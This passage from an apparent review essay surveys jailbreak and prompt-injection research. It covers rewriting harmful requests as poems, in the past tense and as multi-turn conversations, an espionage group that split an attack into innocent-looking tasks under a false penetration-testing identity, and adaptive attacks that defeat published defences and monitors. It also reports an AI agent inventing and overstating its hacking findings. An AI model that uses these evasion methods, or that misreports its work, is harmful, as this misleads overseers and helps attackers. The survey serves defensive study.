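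The humanities benchmark changes even more, because every rewriting adds a scholarly task. Galisai and colleagues acknowledge that they combined an unfamiliar style with a competing objective. Their 55% result is good evidence that models which refuse plain requests often comply with elaborate ones, but it overstates the effect of style alone by an unknown amount.

### When the answer is literary too

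A model might reply to a poem with another poem or with vague remarks about its imagery, neither of which would help an attacker much. The poetry study gives one such remark as an example of a safe answer. The published conversion instructions also required the poems to include a request for an answer that didn't rhyme. Literary replies therefore probably explain little of the rise from 8% to 43%, although the paper doesn't report how many there were.

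The results of the humanities benchmark are less certain. Its judges saw each answer without the request, so they could not check whether a plan for obtaining some "magical instrument" matched the original harm. They could have missed a harmful answer in coded language, or flagged a harmless pastiche because it contained a list of steps. They were also told to mark doubtful answers unsafe, which raises the reported rate of unsafe answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods, the trained classifier and the judge model also disagreed widely about a nested-fiction attack.

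Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, propose a way round this. Their system splits an answer into pieces, extracts those that bear on the original request and judges only the extract. It revises the extract for as long as this raises the score

relevance − β × (1 − conciseness),

where relevance and conciseness run from 0 to 1 and β sets the penalty for padding. An attack succeeds only if the extract fully answers the original request. On 330 answers to jailbreaks, none of which contained a stock refusal, the system agreed with human labels 97.27% of the time. Running it on the answers to the poems and theological disputes would show how many of them an attacker could use.

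### The past tense

Putting a request in the past tense changes it much less than turning it into a poem, and this had already worked in 2024. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people used to do such things. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% when each was tried 20 times in the past tense. A single past-tense attempt, which is the fairer comparison, succeeded on 57%. A stricter judge put the 20-attempt figure at 65%. The rate rose from 0% to 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0% to 27% for Llama-3 8B with a system prompt that encouraged refusal.

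The future tense worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may have contained more harmful requests about the future, or that models treat questions about history as harmless. The second explanation raises the same problem as the poems, because changing the tense can change the question. For example, someone who asks how solvers filled in 7 down in last week's crossword may want an answer that the newspaper has already printed.

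OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview seems to have reasoned in this way. Summaries of its reasoning sometimes included a note that a request might be harmful, but the model then answered because the question was historical. The attack success rate against it was 78%, though many of the answers were too general to help an attacker much.

Extra training could stop the past-tense attack, but it also made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse more harmless requests. When past-tense requests paired with refusals made up 2% of the extra training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 6%. At 5% of the data, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. These results would be expected under mismatched generalisation, but also if the model had simply become more likely to refuse questions about the past.

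All of these models are now old. In *PAST2HARM*, Mukhopadhyay (2026) made a version of the attack work on three image generators, but this version strengthened the historical framing after each refusal and escalated after each success. The result doesn't show whether current chatbots still have the original weakness.

### Why a change of form works

These rewritings may work because safety training doesn't cover the unfamiliar form, because a fictional frame makes the request seem harmless, or because the effort of interpreting a difficult text leads the model to finish the task. The results show that neither a fictional frame nor a difficult text is necessary. Past-tense questions work without either, and the converted poems set no analysis task. Every rewriting in the humanities benchmark succeeded at least 36.8% of the time, including the bureaucratic version, which has no story.

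An analysis task may still make an attack stronger. Five models appear in both large studies, which draw their requests from the same source.

| Model | Prose | Converted poems | Humanities rewritings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9% | 23.3% | 59.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 63.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.5% | 49.6% | 61.5% |

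All five models did worse on the humanities rewritings than on the poems, and those that had resisted the poems best worsened the most, so resistance to one style poorly predicted resistance to another. The added task may explain the drop, but the styles, the rewriting model and two of the three judges also changed. Testing this explanation would require a version that sets the same task on a plainly worded text, which the benchmark does not include.

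Sorokoletova and colleagues used 30 pairs of poems and prose requests to test which features of a poem affect whether Qwen3-14B answers safely. They removed features such as rhyme, metre and imagery from the poems and added them to the prose. On average, changing one feature switched the answer between safe and unsafe in about 16% of cases. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases the rhyme had forced the writer to replace an alarming word with a synonym. Outcomes changed consistently when the researchers put the harmful vocabulary back into the poems and took it out of the prose, but not when they swapped neutral words.

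That makes the absence of triggering cues the best-supported part of the explanation, at least for this model. This seems to conflict with Kwon's finding that removing alarming words barely affected refusals, but Kwon's requests kept their purpose obvious, while a metaphor tends to obscure the purpose as well as the vocabulary. The poems also kept working after the researchers removed several features at once, so the effect probably comes from small changes adding up.

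Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded Qwen3-14B's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each new word draws on each earlier one, and condensed it into 72 numbers per request. From these numbers, a simple classifier could tell poems from prose 98.5% of the time, so overlooking the form is not why the model fails. The classifier could predict whether the answer would be safe only about 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is weak evidence about harm recognition, because the information that decides a refusal may lie elsewhere in the network. The results do suggest that a defence that only detects poetry would be of limited use, because it could not tell dangerous poems from harmless ones.

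### The claim about European rules

Bisconti and colleagues argue that fixed safety tests can overstate a model's robustness, so assessments under the EU's AI Act should include requests written in different styles. Their results support this well. Galisai and colleagues go further, saying that probably none of the companies they tested performs well enough to guarantee compliance with the EU's robustness requirements. They interpret the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to mean that developers should demonstrate control when attackers vary their requests.

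The benchmark alone cannot establish a breach of the code. The paper does not specify what success rate would count as compliance, and it tests answers to single messages rather than everything a company does to prevent misuse. The researchers also chose how to match the benchmark's categories to the code's, and their choices have changed. The poetry study places violent crime under "cyber offence", while the humanities benchmark places it under "harmful manipulation".

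## Harmful work divided into innocent-looking steps

A harmful request disguised by a poem or an invented setting still arrives whole in one message, where a good enough check could find it. An attacker can also split the work across several messages so that no single one contains the harm. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

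Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the programming agent Claude Code to try to break into the computer systems of about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group, which Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, got into a handful of them.

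The operators posed as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and said they were doing defensive testing. This was plausible because companies often hire such firms to attack their systems and report the weaknesses (*penetration testing*). The operators also built a program that broke each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave these to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The program kept track of the whole attack, so the instances worked without the wider context.

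Anthropic's shorter public summary describes a slightly different cover story: the operators told Claude that it was an employee of the security firm. In both versions the operators combined a false identity with divided work, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more. The two tactics probably depended on each other, since even a network scan is suspicious without the owner's permission.

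Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people made decisions at perhaps four to six points in each attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. At the busiest times, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

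This sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025, when the campaign was already under way. Over the next ten days, the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

When hacking, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

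### Doubts about the evidence

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected complaints from many security specialists, chiefly that the report contained no *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. The report didn't name the hacking tools either, so outsiders could verify very little of it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta published open-weight models, so it also had a commercial interest in the argument.

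Academics interviewed for Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* doubted the 80% to 90% figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, thought the campaign looked more like advanced automation under human direction, partly because people had to correct Claude's errors. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also suspected exaggeration. The figure is hard to assess because Anthropic doesn't say whether it is a share of hours, commands, decisions or something else, and each would give a different percentage.

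How the group got past Claude's refusals is less disputed. Ajao found the account of the divided tasks believable, and Mitrokotsa accepted that the group got round the safeguards mainly by dividing the tasks and pretending to do penetration testing.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the following September, partly addresses the complaint about evidence, although the company doesn't present it as a reply. It gives indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage operation, one of whose methods Microsoft had already described in July. It also reports that the way of working seen in 2025 has spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This makes the 2025 report more believable, but the evidence that report lacked is still missing.

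### Why checking each message is not enough

Suppose that the crossword chatbot from earlier sections may give hints but must never reveal a solution. A user who wants 7 down has a list of 32,768 seven-letter words in alphabetical order. The user asks whether the solution comes before the word in the middle of the list, and the chatbot answers, since this is a very weak hint. The user crosses out half the list and asks the same question about the middle of what remains. After n questions the number of words left is

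32,768 / 2^n,

which is 1 when n is 15. The user has the solution, although no message asked for it and no reply contained it. A filter that reads each question and answer separately has nothing to block, because only the sequence breaks the rule.

The espionage campaign worked in a similar way. Administrators scan networks and test passwords every day, and these tasks become an attack only when they are combined and used against a target that has not agreed to them. The filters that Choi and Kwon tested failed for a related reason. They received a proposed action without the circumstances that made it harmful.

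In many *multi-turn* attacks, which are spread over several messages, the later messages are openly harmful and the earlier ones are meant to make the model more willing. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) describes tests of this kind by Alice, the AI safety company where Klempner works. In February 2026, its researchers posed as lone would-be attackers and used ordinary conversation to try to persuade several leading models to help them. In one 54-page session, a model helped with every stage from obtaining dangerous biological material to using it. Specialists in biology and chemistry reviewed the outputs, and Alice counted a failure only when they judged the information both highly unsafe and usable.

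Klempner gives no failure rates and doesn't name the models that failed, so his account shows that such failures happen but not how often. By the end of the long session, the user was asking how to evade the authorities, and a check on that message alone might have caught the problem. The model carried on because each request was only a small step beyond what it had already helped with. In other cases, a model may refuse one stage of a project and help with the next. Klempner writes that such a model has merely "divided its compliance".

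Reading the messages together can help because weak evidence adds up. Let O be the odds that a user is malicious before the conversation starts, and let Lᵢ be how many times likelier message i is to come from a malicious user than from an honest one. If the messages are independent once the user's purpose is fixed, the odds after n messages are

O × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ.

If one user in 10,000 is malicious, and a malicious user is five times as likely as an honest one to send each message, the chance that the sender is malicious is only 0.05% after one message but about 61% after six. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that messages are independent, which real messages are not. A careful attacker can also keep the likelihood ratio L close to 1 for every message by sending only what an honest professional would send, as the espionage group tried to do.

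### Cisco's multi-turn tests

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the network equipment company Cisco, is the broadest comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on commercial models. It covers 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Cisco sells guardrails for multi-turn AI systems, so it benefits commercially if customers believe that the models' own safeguards are weak.

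Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test consisted of 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, about 4.8 per conversation. The attacker could adapt after each reply. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on eight of the models.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
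| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but fails more than twice as often in conversation. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reports a similar pattern in Cisco's earlier tests of open-weight models, where attacks over several turns succeeded 25.86% to 92.78% of the time, two to ten times the rates for single prompts.

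The differences in the table can't be attributed to extra turns alone. All three of Amazon's models did better in the multi-turn test, which would be strange if only the length of the conversation had changed. The two tests also used different sets of attacks, and Cisco deliberately included single prompts with high success rates. The multi-turn rates are also percentages of attacks, not conversations. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was 11.2%. If its conversations were of average length, anywhere from 11% to about 54% of them could have contained at least one success, depending on how the successes clustered.

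An attack counted as successful if Cisco's labelling process recorded that the attacker had achieved the objective. Conley and Chang took these labels as given. They don't say to what extent people, rather than software, assigned the labels, and they warn against treating the results as true rates of harm. The objectives varied greatly in seriousness. They included both "murder", where attacks succeeded 61% of the time, and branded content, where they succeeded 48% of the time. The models were tested without the extra filters that a finished product may have.

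Gradual escalation was the least effective of five multi-turn strategies, at 20%, and role-play was the most effective, at 30%. The choice of model mattered far more, since the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart for every strategy.

In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, relying on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. It also gave success rates from 8% to 88% across 15 models. Conley and Chang's report from May gives the same range, but it covers all kinds of harm, with no separate rate for biology and no five-turn limit. The July article is therefore evidence that the three chatbots can give out information about biological weapons, but it doesn't show how often they do.

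### How extremists get past refusals

There is less public evidence about real terrorists than there is from tests, because security agencies seldom release the conversations. The available evidence suggests fairly simple methods. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) cites researchers who watched people in extremists' messaging channels exchange prompts and links to conversations, work out together how to get the answers they wanted, and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. In interviews with Cambridge University researchers, members of Boko Haram described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan attacks and repair weapons.

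Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorist use of the internet, has recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI gave operational help. A list like this shows that people obtained help, but seldom whether the model first refused or how they got around the refusal. Some of the help may have come from requests that looked ordinary to the model.

The organisation's own tests are more informative about the second possibility. It sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 models, and 32% of the answers were usable. The models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose, but with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research and the technical content stayed the same. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms.

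Each of these requests was a single message, so persistent users would probably succeed more often. In one of Klempner's examples, a model refused a request about an explosive device, then answered it when the tester added one word that made the question hypothetical. An attacker who can get an answer this easily has little reason to divide the work into dozens of steps. That may explain why the clearest documented case of task division involves a well-resourced espionage group and a model with comparatively strong safeguards.

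Experts also disagree about how much such help adds to what a search engine offers. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that would-be attackers can find bomb-making information fairly easily without AI, and that AI is unlikely to make an attack more successful. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, replies that a chatbot can coach its user, which a manual can't do.

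### Judging whole conversations

Klempner proposes asking whether a legitimate user would have any reason to follow the path a conversation has taken. A monitoring model can judge this by reading the whole conversation so far instead of only the latest message. Rereading everything after each message requires n(n + 1)/2 message readings for a conversation of n messages, or 5,050 for 100 messages, though a provider can avoid much of this work by checking less often or storing earlier computation.

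False alarms are harder to avoid. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,999, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be right. If the provider blocks every flagged conversation, it turns away thousands of honest users. If staff check the alarms first, they must read those users' conversations.

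The honest users most at risk of being blocked are those whose work resembles an attack, such as penetration testers and biologists. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI's executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because this might block health researchers.

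A monitor that reads one conversation at a time would also have had trouble detecting the espionage campaign, because the operators' program spread the work over many sessions. The crossword solver could similarly ask each of the 15 questions in a new chat.

### Monitoring accounts

To link the sessions, a provider has to monitor the account as a whole. It can then look for patterns such as inhuman speed, many targets at once or the same project continuing across several chats. It also has to keep past conversations long enough to compare them (a later section covers Anthropic's data retention rules). Users lose some privacy even if no person ever reads their chats, and the stored records could leak or end up in court.

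The method has gaps. When extremists share a subscription, one account's history mixes the activity of several people. An attacker can also spread the steps across several accounts or companies, or run some of them on a private copy of an open-weight model. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of its own models.

Software companies can trace users further by putting hidden markers in their products. Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam told IT Brief UK that such markers have a long history and that AI vendors have good reason to want them. Critics object that the markers can work without users' knowledge.

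A provider that monitors its users must also decide what to do when it suspects one of them. OpenAI suspended the accounts of users who had asked about poisons and biological weapons. But DW reports that the Canadian province of British Columbia plans to sue the company for failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later carried out a mass school shooting. If providers called the police on slight suspicion, they would expose many novelists, researchers and angry teenagers to investigation, but if they waited for strong evidence, they would miss some real attackers.

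### Verifying users

Klempner also recommends reserving advanced scientific help for people who have given some proof of identity. This could reduce false alarms, since a known virologist could ask questions that a stranger couldn't. He argues that it would also deter some attackers, because people behave differently when they think somebody knows who they are. However, users must hand over identity documents or details of their employer, and students, independent researchers and people in countries with poor records may lose access.

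Proof of identity is weak evidence of good intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Credentials might have helped such users get access.

Attackers can also use someone else's identity. The espionage group only had to claim that it worked for a security firm, and checking that claim would have made its task harder. But in one of the criminal operations that Anthropic described in 2026, the attackers stole a customer's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check when the account was opened would not have stopped them, because it would have verified the customer whose key they later stole.

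## Twelve published defences tested by attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences for language models. In the original tests, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the rates rose above 90%.

Only two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The researchers tested the other ten against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. In both cases the attacker looks for text that makes a model misbehave, so the lessons about testing apply to both, although some of the remedies do not.

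### Four kinds of defence

Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special markers, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds instructions that a program has optimised against known jailbreaks. Three others train the model on examples of attacks, and four are filters that try to detect attacks.

The remaining two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden word while ignoring the suspect text, and treats failure to repeat the word as a sign that the model followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent attempts the same actions, something in the material it read must have prompted them.

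| Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting 99%, Prompt Sandwiching 95%, RPO 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Filters | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI Detector 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Secrets | Data Sentinel 100%, MELON 95% |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%, and Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) gives StruQ's published rate as under 2%, against attacks that used no optimisation. Nasr and colleagues themselves tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching with fixed attacks and found success rates as low as 1%.

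The adaptive attackers, some human and some automated, proposed an input, scored the result and revised the most promising attempts. The researchers checked the successes by hand. They roughly followed each defence's original test, so the rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences.

Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles tasks such as messaging and booking travel. Its standard fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who added a useless filter to GPT-5 Mini and ran only the fixed attack would have seen no successful attacks and might have credited the filter.

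Some defences helped a little. Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini to 47%, but made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without the filter.

### The human contest

More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes. They planted text in material that an agent would read, then watched its reasoning and actions. Nobody told them which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. Competitors beat all 40 challenges.

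People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 tries at each. That comparison favours the people, since there were hundreds of them and only one run of the program. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

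Most individual attempts failed. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If every attempt had an independent 0.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 173 tries. MELON may stop most casual attackers but still fail when many people attack it. These percentages are rough because they depend on who entered each challenge and how often they tried.

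### Why a defence can pass fixed tests

One reason is that developers fit a defence to the attacks they test it with. If a newspaper trains its crossword chatbot to resist a hundred known tricks for extracting solutions, a perfect score on those tricks is weak evidence that it will resist a new one.

Training a model on more machine-generated attacks doesn't necessarily help. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a program that learned to attack a small model settled on two templates and kept producing variations of them. Training the model on these attacks lowered the average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, but raised it for one family from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive search still succeeded 40% of the time.

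A defence can also pass because it hides the signal that an automated search needs. Research on image classifiers provides the clearest examples. Let L(x, y) be a measure of how wrong a classifier is about an image x whose correct label is y. The standard attack starts from a real image and repeatedly applies

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))),

where the gradient ∇L shows which way to change each pixel, α is the size of the step, and Proj keeps the result close to the original image. Now suppose that a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values before the classifier sees it. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero and the search stays where it is. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but the program has no way of telling that it is getting closer to one.

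Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. One of their techniques deals with rounding and similar clean-up steps. If g is the clean-up step, f is the classifier and g(x) is close to x, the attacker can use the approximation

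gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x).

The attacker runs the defence normally but ignores the clean-up step when working out how to change the input, which restores the signal that guides the attack.

The other two defences used adversarial training, and at least one of them held up. It generated fresh attacks throughout training and kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues found nothing to contradict its developers' claims.

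By 2020, nearly all developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen newer defences and got round them all. Many developers had reused an attack that broke someone else's defence without redesigning it for their own. The successful attacks were generally simpler than the ones the developers had tried, but no single attack worked on every defence. A developer's report that a defence passed an adaptive test is therefore weak evidence if little effort went into the attack.

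Something similar happened with Data Sentinel, where the automated attacker's early attempts all scored poorly. It then found a few inputs that partly worked and improved quickly from there. A tester with a smaller budget could have stopped before that point and reported that the defence worked.

### Whether language-model research is repeating the mistake

Eight months before Nasr and colleagues published their results, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) warned in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that research on language models risked repeating the failures of earlier work on defences. They count more than 50 defences from leading venues, mostly for image classifiers, that later adaptive attacks defeated. They blame these failures on a preference for better benchmark numbers over careful evaluation.

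They also think that language models make the problem harder, partly because, as Rando and colleagues argue, "harmful" has no agreed definition. For example, some robustness tests count copying copyrighted text as a failure, even for models never trained to avoid it. Commercial models add another difficulty because they change. Some became resistant to GCG strings after Zou and colleagues published the attack, and outsiders can't tell whether the developers fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the known strings.

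Their main remedy is to study robustness separately from harm. A researcher could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular secret input, then measure how well different attacks extract the key. It would be clear whether an attack had succeeded, and the researcher would know that a working input exists, so a failure to find one would be a failure of the attack. A researcher could also test for one narrow harm that a program can easily detect, such as the use of slurs.

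Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to work mainly on open models, companies to keep fixed versions of commercial models available for study, and the field to share leaderboards and test code. They acknowledge that simplified tests could miss real dangers. People discovered the past-tense jailbreak by trying real requests, and a test about a hidden key might not have revealed it.

If every defence needs its own attack, as the findings on image classifiers suggest, a leaderboard with a fixed set of attacks also gives developers something new to fit their defences to. Schwinn and colleagues still call adaptive attacks crucial, so their proposal makes most sense as a way to compare attacks and discard weak defences, not to show that a high-ranked defence is robust.

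They also predicted that outsiders were unlikely to break language-model defences on the scale seen with image classifiers, because the work would cost too much. This soon proved wrong. Later in 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defences, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes another 2025 study that got past eight prompt-injection defences more than half the time. But Nasr's team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so academic groups may still struggle to pay for such tests.

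### Attackers with limited budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power and knows how the defence works, as is normal in computer security. They set out to test whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues object that real attackers have finite budgets, so a defence that makes attacks expensive enough can deter them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that repeated attempts also risk detection.

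This objection is a weak argument for most of these defences, though it is fair in general. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 tries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, and an attacker who can make 13 tries can nearly always make 46.

A better reason for caution is that the test attackers had information that real attackers might lack. When attacking a filter, the search program could use the filter's confidence score. Contestants could watch the agent work, whereas someone who plants text on a web page may never learn how the agent responded.

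He and colleagues also found a smaller effect when they retested seven of the twelve defences on a small Qwen model. Averaged over the most successful attack on each defence, success rates were 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a small Llama model the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. They ran the adaptive attacks on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, so the true gap may be even smaller. Rates above 90% evidently depend on a strong attacker and a susceptible model, though a rate of 41.8% would still be bad for an agent with access to someone's bank account.

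Attacks on well-defended models are more likely to succeed with repeated attempts too. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues quote results for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a programming agent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). Adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The success rate rose more slowly than it would have if the attempts were independent, so some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others.

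### Limiting what an attack can achieve

Some defences restrict the agent's actions instead of trying to recognise attacks. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, plans the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted material, so a planted instruction can't add a step to the plan. Progent checks each action against a list of what the task requires. Database programmers dealt with a similar problem by fixing the structure of a command before inserting a user's text into it, which worked better than trying to spot malicious text.

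Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent plans its actions in advance, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They add that such defences suit only some tasks. An agent that has to read an email and act on its contents can't plan every action in advance.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on a small open-weight model. Progent cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers wrote only one adaptive attack, by hand, and its lower success rate suggests it may have been a poor one. They also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a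 language model.

*INFUSE* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Neither Progent nor a system modelled on CaMeL reduced successful attacks by a statistically significant amount. The researchers had adapted both systems to a different setting and warn that the result may not apply to other versions.

These methods do much less against jailbreaks. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Restricting an agent's actions also can't help when the harm is in the text of its answer.

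Ordinary program code can check an answer if the developer knows exactly what must not appear in it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups for protecting secrets against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the surrounding code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. A newspaper could use such a filter to block any reply that contains the crossword solution to 7 down. The filter would not stop a user who finds the solution by asking questions that repeatedly halve a word list, because none of the replies contains the word. A developer also cannot list every harmful answer in advance.

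### Defences tested adaptively from the start

Several defences published in 2026 came with adaptive tests. The most promising is RETA, from He and colleagues, which trains an agent to check whether its next action follows from the user's task, which an attacker can't change by rewording the planted text. The training also rewards a simulated attacker for finding new strategies, so that it doesn't keep repeating one that works. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time on one model and 3.75% on another, and none succeeded more than 10% of the time.

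*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a proved limit on what untrusted text can authorise with other protections that its developers could only measure. The proved limit held against every kind of attacker, while the other protections weakened modestly. The test used only 30 scenarios and an attack budget of ten. In one version, the attacker got no clear sign of whether an attempt had worked, which makes a low success rate harder to interpret.

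*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two fixed defences against an adaptive jailbreak that succeeded half the time on an unprotected system. The defences lowered its success rate only to 39.9% and 35.2%. As late as November 2026, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) noted that the developers of one recent defence for web-browsing agents had not considered attacks tailored to it.

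Training a defence against an attacker that keeps improving may prepare it only for that attacker. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that collects and combines new strategies, and tried it on models that two earlier teams had trained against their own evolving attackers. It succeeded more than 92% of the time against all of them. The team then used its attacker to train a filter, which caught an average of 95.0% of harmful inputs across nine benchmarks and let through nearly all the harmless ones on standard tests. These results don't show whether the filter would do as well against an attacker that another team designed to beat it, a test the two earlier defences failed.

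## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, after thousands of hours of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government restricted access because of a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone until 1 July. Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Anthropic had warned at launch that some jailbreaks would succeed, and much of the argument was therefore about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model.

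### Layers of protection

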